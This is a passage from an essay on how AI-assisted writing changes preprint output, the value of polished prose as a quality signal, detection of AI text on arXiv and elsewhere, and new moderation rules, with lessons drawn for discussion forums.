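odds that a well-written post is careful = (careful posts / careless posts) × (share of careful posts that read well / share of careless posts that read well)

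That last ratio falls from 4 to about 1.1, although nobody in the example thinks less carefully than before. Someone who opens only well-written posts has to read about 460 of them to find 100 careful ones, up from 200. Readers do benefit from the 30 careful posts that used to read badly and now read well, but 520 more careless posts now read well too.

AI drafting may also change how much people post. If it doubled the number of careless posts without changing the number of careful ones, only 12 percent of well-written posts would be careful.

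### Output in two million preprints

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues looked for both effects in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025). They studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law).

The researchers had no record of who had used a model, so they inferred it from abstracts. They counted how often each word appeared in abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts, and counted again. They flagged an abstract as AI-assisted if its words looked more like the rewrites than the originals. They treated an author as having adopted AI from the month of their first flagged abstract, and compared the author's output before and after with that of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts.

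Adopting language models was associated with a rise in output of 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on bioRxiv and 60 percent on SSRN. The rise was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at about 89 percent on both bioRxiv and SSRN. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it was 40 and 46 percent respectively. The gap was smaller on arXiv. This fits the idea that models most help researchers who find writing in English hardest, though a name is only a rough guide to someone's first language.

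The method for dating adoption turned out to have a flaw. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that it can produce a rise even if AI has no effect:

1. The more papers an author posts in a month, the more likely it is that the detector flags at least one. The first flagged month therefore tends to be a busy one.
2. The month before it contains no flagged papers, by definition, so it tends to be a slow one.
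3. The study used that slow month as its baseline, so the ordinary months that follow look like an improvement.

If the detector flags a share *p* of papers at random, and output varies randomly from month to month, then

apparent rise = 1 / (1 − *p*) − 1

A detector that flags 15 percent of papers would therefore show a rise of about 18 percent even if there were no real increase. Renault and colleagues also replaced the detector with a meaningless rule that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find". On average, these words gave an apparent rise of about 45 percent, slightly more than the 43 percent the team got when it reproduced the original analysis.

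The original team, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), replied in August 2026 with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accepted that the flaw was real but argued that it was too small to explain their result. When they flagged papers at random at the same rate as the detector, the real detector still showed about 13 percent more output than the random one. Among researchers whose papers the detector had flagged in 2023, output was 17 percent higher in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, or 25 percent higher with a stricter threshold. The same test on data from before ChatGPT showed no rise. The comparison between 2022 and 2024 has no control group, so it may include growth unrelated to AI. A more cautious design, which the team expected to understate the link, gave about 7 percent.

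So AI users probably posted more, but perhaps by much less than the headline figures. Neither version of the analysis can show that AI caused the increase, because researchers choose when to start using a model, and someone with three papers to finish has more reason to start than someone with none. The detector also misses authors who heavily edit a model's text, and it can't identify which coauthor used the model.

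### Complex writing and later publication

The more important finding about good prose concerns which preprints got published. Kusumegi and colleagues measured each text's complexity by reversing a standard readability formula, so that longer sentences and longer words scored higher. They checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

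Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. AI-assisted papers also had more complex writing on average. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for field and month of posting. It also appeared in 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, where they could use reviewers' scores instead of waiting for publication.

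This result is stronger than the worked example predicts. In the example, good writing stops being useful but never becomes a bad sign. The reversal has at least two plausible explanations, which the study can't separate. Authors with weak results may rely on the model most, and the heaviest use may produce the most elaborate prose. Or reviewers may recognise the style and mark it down, in which case some of the lower scores would reflect dislike of AI text rather than weak research.

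It also measured complexity rather than clarity, so a good distillation, with short sentences and plain words, would get a low score. The reversal is therefore evidence against using impressive prose to judge research, but we can learn little from it about whether a model can make a difficult result easier to follow.

The rise in output does not show that researchers writing in a second language got more of their work accepted. A 2026 editorial in *Organization Science*, a management journal, reported that submissions had risen 42 percent since November 2022 and that manuscripts with more AI text were rejected more often. Teams from institutions outside the English-speaking world saw little improvement in their chances of publication. This is one journal in one field, but it suggests that English may not have been the main obstacle for many of these teams' papers.

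### A wider range of citations

Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Kusumegi and colleagues compared people who reached arXiv through Bing with people who came through Google, before and after the change. The study's most encouraging result is that Bing users began opening books 26 percent more often, as well as newer and less-cited papers. After adopting AI, authors also cited about 12 percent more books, and the works they cited were about four months newer and slightly less famous.

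Models may therefore help researchers find work they would have missed. The analysis of reference lists relied on the same disputed dating of adoption, but the Bing comparison did not. Mathijs de Vaan, one of the researchers, said in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that the team counted only citations it could confirm were real. Some of the team later estimated that by August 2025 about 0.4 percent of citations on arXiv and 1.9 percent on SSRN were to works that don't exist.

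### How much AI text papers and reviews contain

The *Science* data end in June 2024, and AI text has become far more common since. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) ran Pangram on samples of arXiv abstracts. *MELD* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) ran its own detector on 5.7 million sections of papers, with the threshold set to flag 1 percent of sections from 2016 to 2022. *SnapJudge* (2026) introduced a detector for mathematical writing, with a threshold meant to flag only one human passage in 10,000.

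| Text on arXiv | Share flagged earlier | Latest share | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of computer-science review and position papers | 7.4% (2023) | 43.3% (2025) | Elazar and Antoniak |
| Other computer-science abstracts | 2.7% (2023) | 23.3% (2025) | Elazar and Antoniak |
| Sections of papers in all fields | 4.1% (2023) | 25.4% (January–July 2026) | Li and colleagues |
| Mathematical proofs | 0.008% (before ChatGPT) | 17.6% (August 2026) | *SnapJudge* |

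The rows aren't comparable with one another. The upward trend is much more certain than the exact level, which depends heavily on the detector. When a quantum physicist ran two detectors on the same abstracts from April 2026, Pangram flagged 27 percent and GPTZero flagged 41 percent.

A flagged abstract doesn't mean that a model wrote the paper. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 computer-science papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 58 percent. Li and colleagues' detector, which also predicts what the model was asked to do, classified most flagged sections as polished or paraphrased and fewer than 2 percent as written from scratch. The change was greatest in conclusions, discussions and summaries of related work, and smaller in methods and results. If those predictions are right, most of the flagged text is AI-edited, and LessWrong would require authors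 to mark it if the editing was substantial.

Reviewers use models too. In 2025, Li and colleagues' detector flagged ICLR review summaries 1.7 times as often as sections of arXiv papers, though the two rates were measured against separate baselines. Flagged and unflagged reviews gave similar ratings. Papers with the most AI-like abstracts received lower ratings, but the chance of acceptance was roughly flat for all except the tenth of papers with the most AI-like abstracts, where it dropped. That fits the suspicion that the heaviest AI use goes with the weakest work and that ordinary polishing makes little difference.

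No one appears to have measured AI text in alignment papers. The nearest figure comes from Elazar and Antoniak, who found that Pangram flagged 15.9 percent of abstracts in a topic that the library database OpenAlex calls "Safety Research". In the same sample, it flagged 9.9 percent of abstracts in arXiv's machine-learning category and 20.2 percent in Computers and Society. But the OpenAlex topic isn't limited to AI alignment, and the researchers found wrong topics on 2 of the 20 papers they checked by hand.

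### New rules on preprint servers

arXiv made its first major change on 31 October 2025. Its computer-science section announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that review articles and position papers must pass peer review at a journal or conference before authors submit them. Moderators had noticed a lot of AI text in such papers, but arXiv published no figures.

Elazar and Antoniak's work was partly a test of this decision. They found a higher rate of AI text in review papers, but other papers were so much more numerous that they included almost six times as many AI-written ones. By their classification, the rule covers about 3 percent of papers on computer vision, half of those in Computers and Society, and 60 percent of those labelled "Safety Research". They mention one defence of the rule, which is that it targets the kind of paper a model can produce most easily. But reviews are the closest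 thing on arXiv to distillation, so a researcher who wants to explain other people's safety work quickly now has more reason to do it on a forum.

SocArXiv, a smaller server for social science, paused most submissions about AI in November 2025. Its director, Philip Cohen, said the pause gave moderators some relief for about three months and time to write a policy, which followed in March 2026. The policy aims to reduce the volume of AI-generated papers and encourage honest disclosure without moderators spending too long on each paper. SocArXiv's moderators rely on their own judgement and, unlike LessWrong's, refuse to use automated systems. Cohen promised fairness but not perfect consistency, and referred people with AI-written papers to aiXiv, a server that accepts them.

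Encouraging disclosure may not achieve much. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) covers 7,251 articles, of which a detector flagged 195 for AI-generated text. Only six of those disclosed the use of a model in the writing. The EA Forum had similar trouble with disclosures.

In May 2026, arXiv announced a penalty for authors who don't check a model's output. They face a one-year ban, after which a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before they can post them. The evidence has to be "incontrovertible", such as references to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's comments left in the text. CERN Courier (2026) gives the example of a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that a moderator flags the paper, the section head confirms the evidence, and the author can appeal.

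Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer-science section, said in a statement reproduced by FlowingData (2026) that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". Gwern had said much the same about *Solar Storms*. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but said arXiv might not be able to police it at scale. The ban also catches only careless authors, because someone who deletes the chatbot's comments and checks that the references exist can still submit an empty paper.

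Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 by September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The artificial-intelligence section grew more than sixfold in those last two years. arXiv's latest rule, in force since 1 October 2026, limits each person to two submissions per calendar month. Rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time, The Insider (2026) reported. A paper with several authors counts only for the one who uploads it, so four coauthors who take turns can still submit eight papers a month.

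Dietterich said that a fairly small share of authors submitted many low-quality papers and took up far too much of the moderators' time. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), an earlier analysis of 1.1 million papers up to September 2024, found more signs of AI in the work of authors who posted preprints more often. Limiting the number of submissions makes sense against such authors because moderators don't have to decide whether a person or AI wrote the text. The limit also holds back productive groups with good results, and arXiv describes it as a stopgap.

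### What carries over to forums

Preprints and forum posts both depend on unpaid or overworked people to sort submissions quickly, and both used to benefit from the effort that writing took. Good prose should therefore be a weaker sign of quality on forums too, and this may matter more there. A preprint usually comes with named authors and an institution, and Kusumegi and colleagues feared that editors would fall back on these as prose became less informative. A newcomer to LessWrong often has neither, so the moderator has little to judge except the text. Established users have karma and past posts, which give readers a reason to prefer them even when a newcomer has written something better.

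The reversal for complex writing is less likely to carry over exactly to LessWrong. Academic reviewers seem to have rewarded elaborate prose before AI, whereas LessWrong's moderators ask newcomers to put the main point near the top, and its users often write informally. The data also end in June 2024, and the models have changed a great deal since then.

Forums have no equivalent of a journal's decision to accept or reject a paper, and karma is a poor substitute because voters may react to a familiar name or an interesting title. The quantum physicist who compared detectors also looked at SciRate, where researchers in that field upvote preprints, and found that abstracts that looked AI-written received about as many upvotes as the others. The research may have been equally good, but people can upvote a paper for its topic without reading past the abstract, so similar vote counts are weak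 evidence of similar quality.

One advantage forums have over preprints is quick replies. Readers could point out the errors in *Solar Storms* directly to its author, while a preprint's author may never hear from readers. But someone first has to read a post closely enough to notice a problem, and the large number of well-written posts makes it harder to know which ones deserve a close reading.
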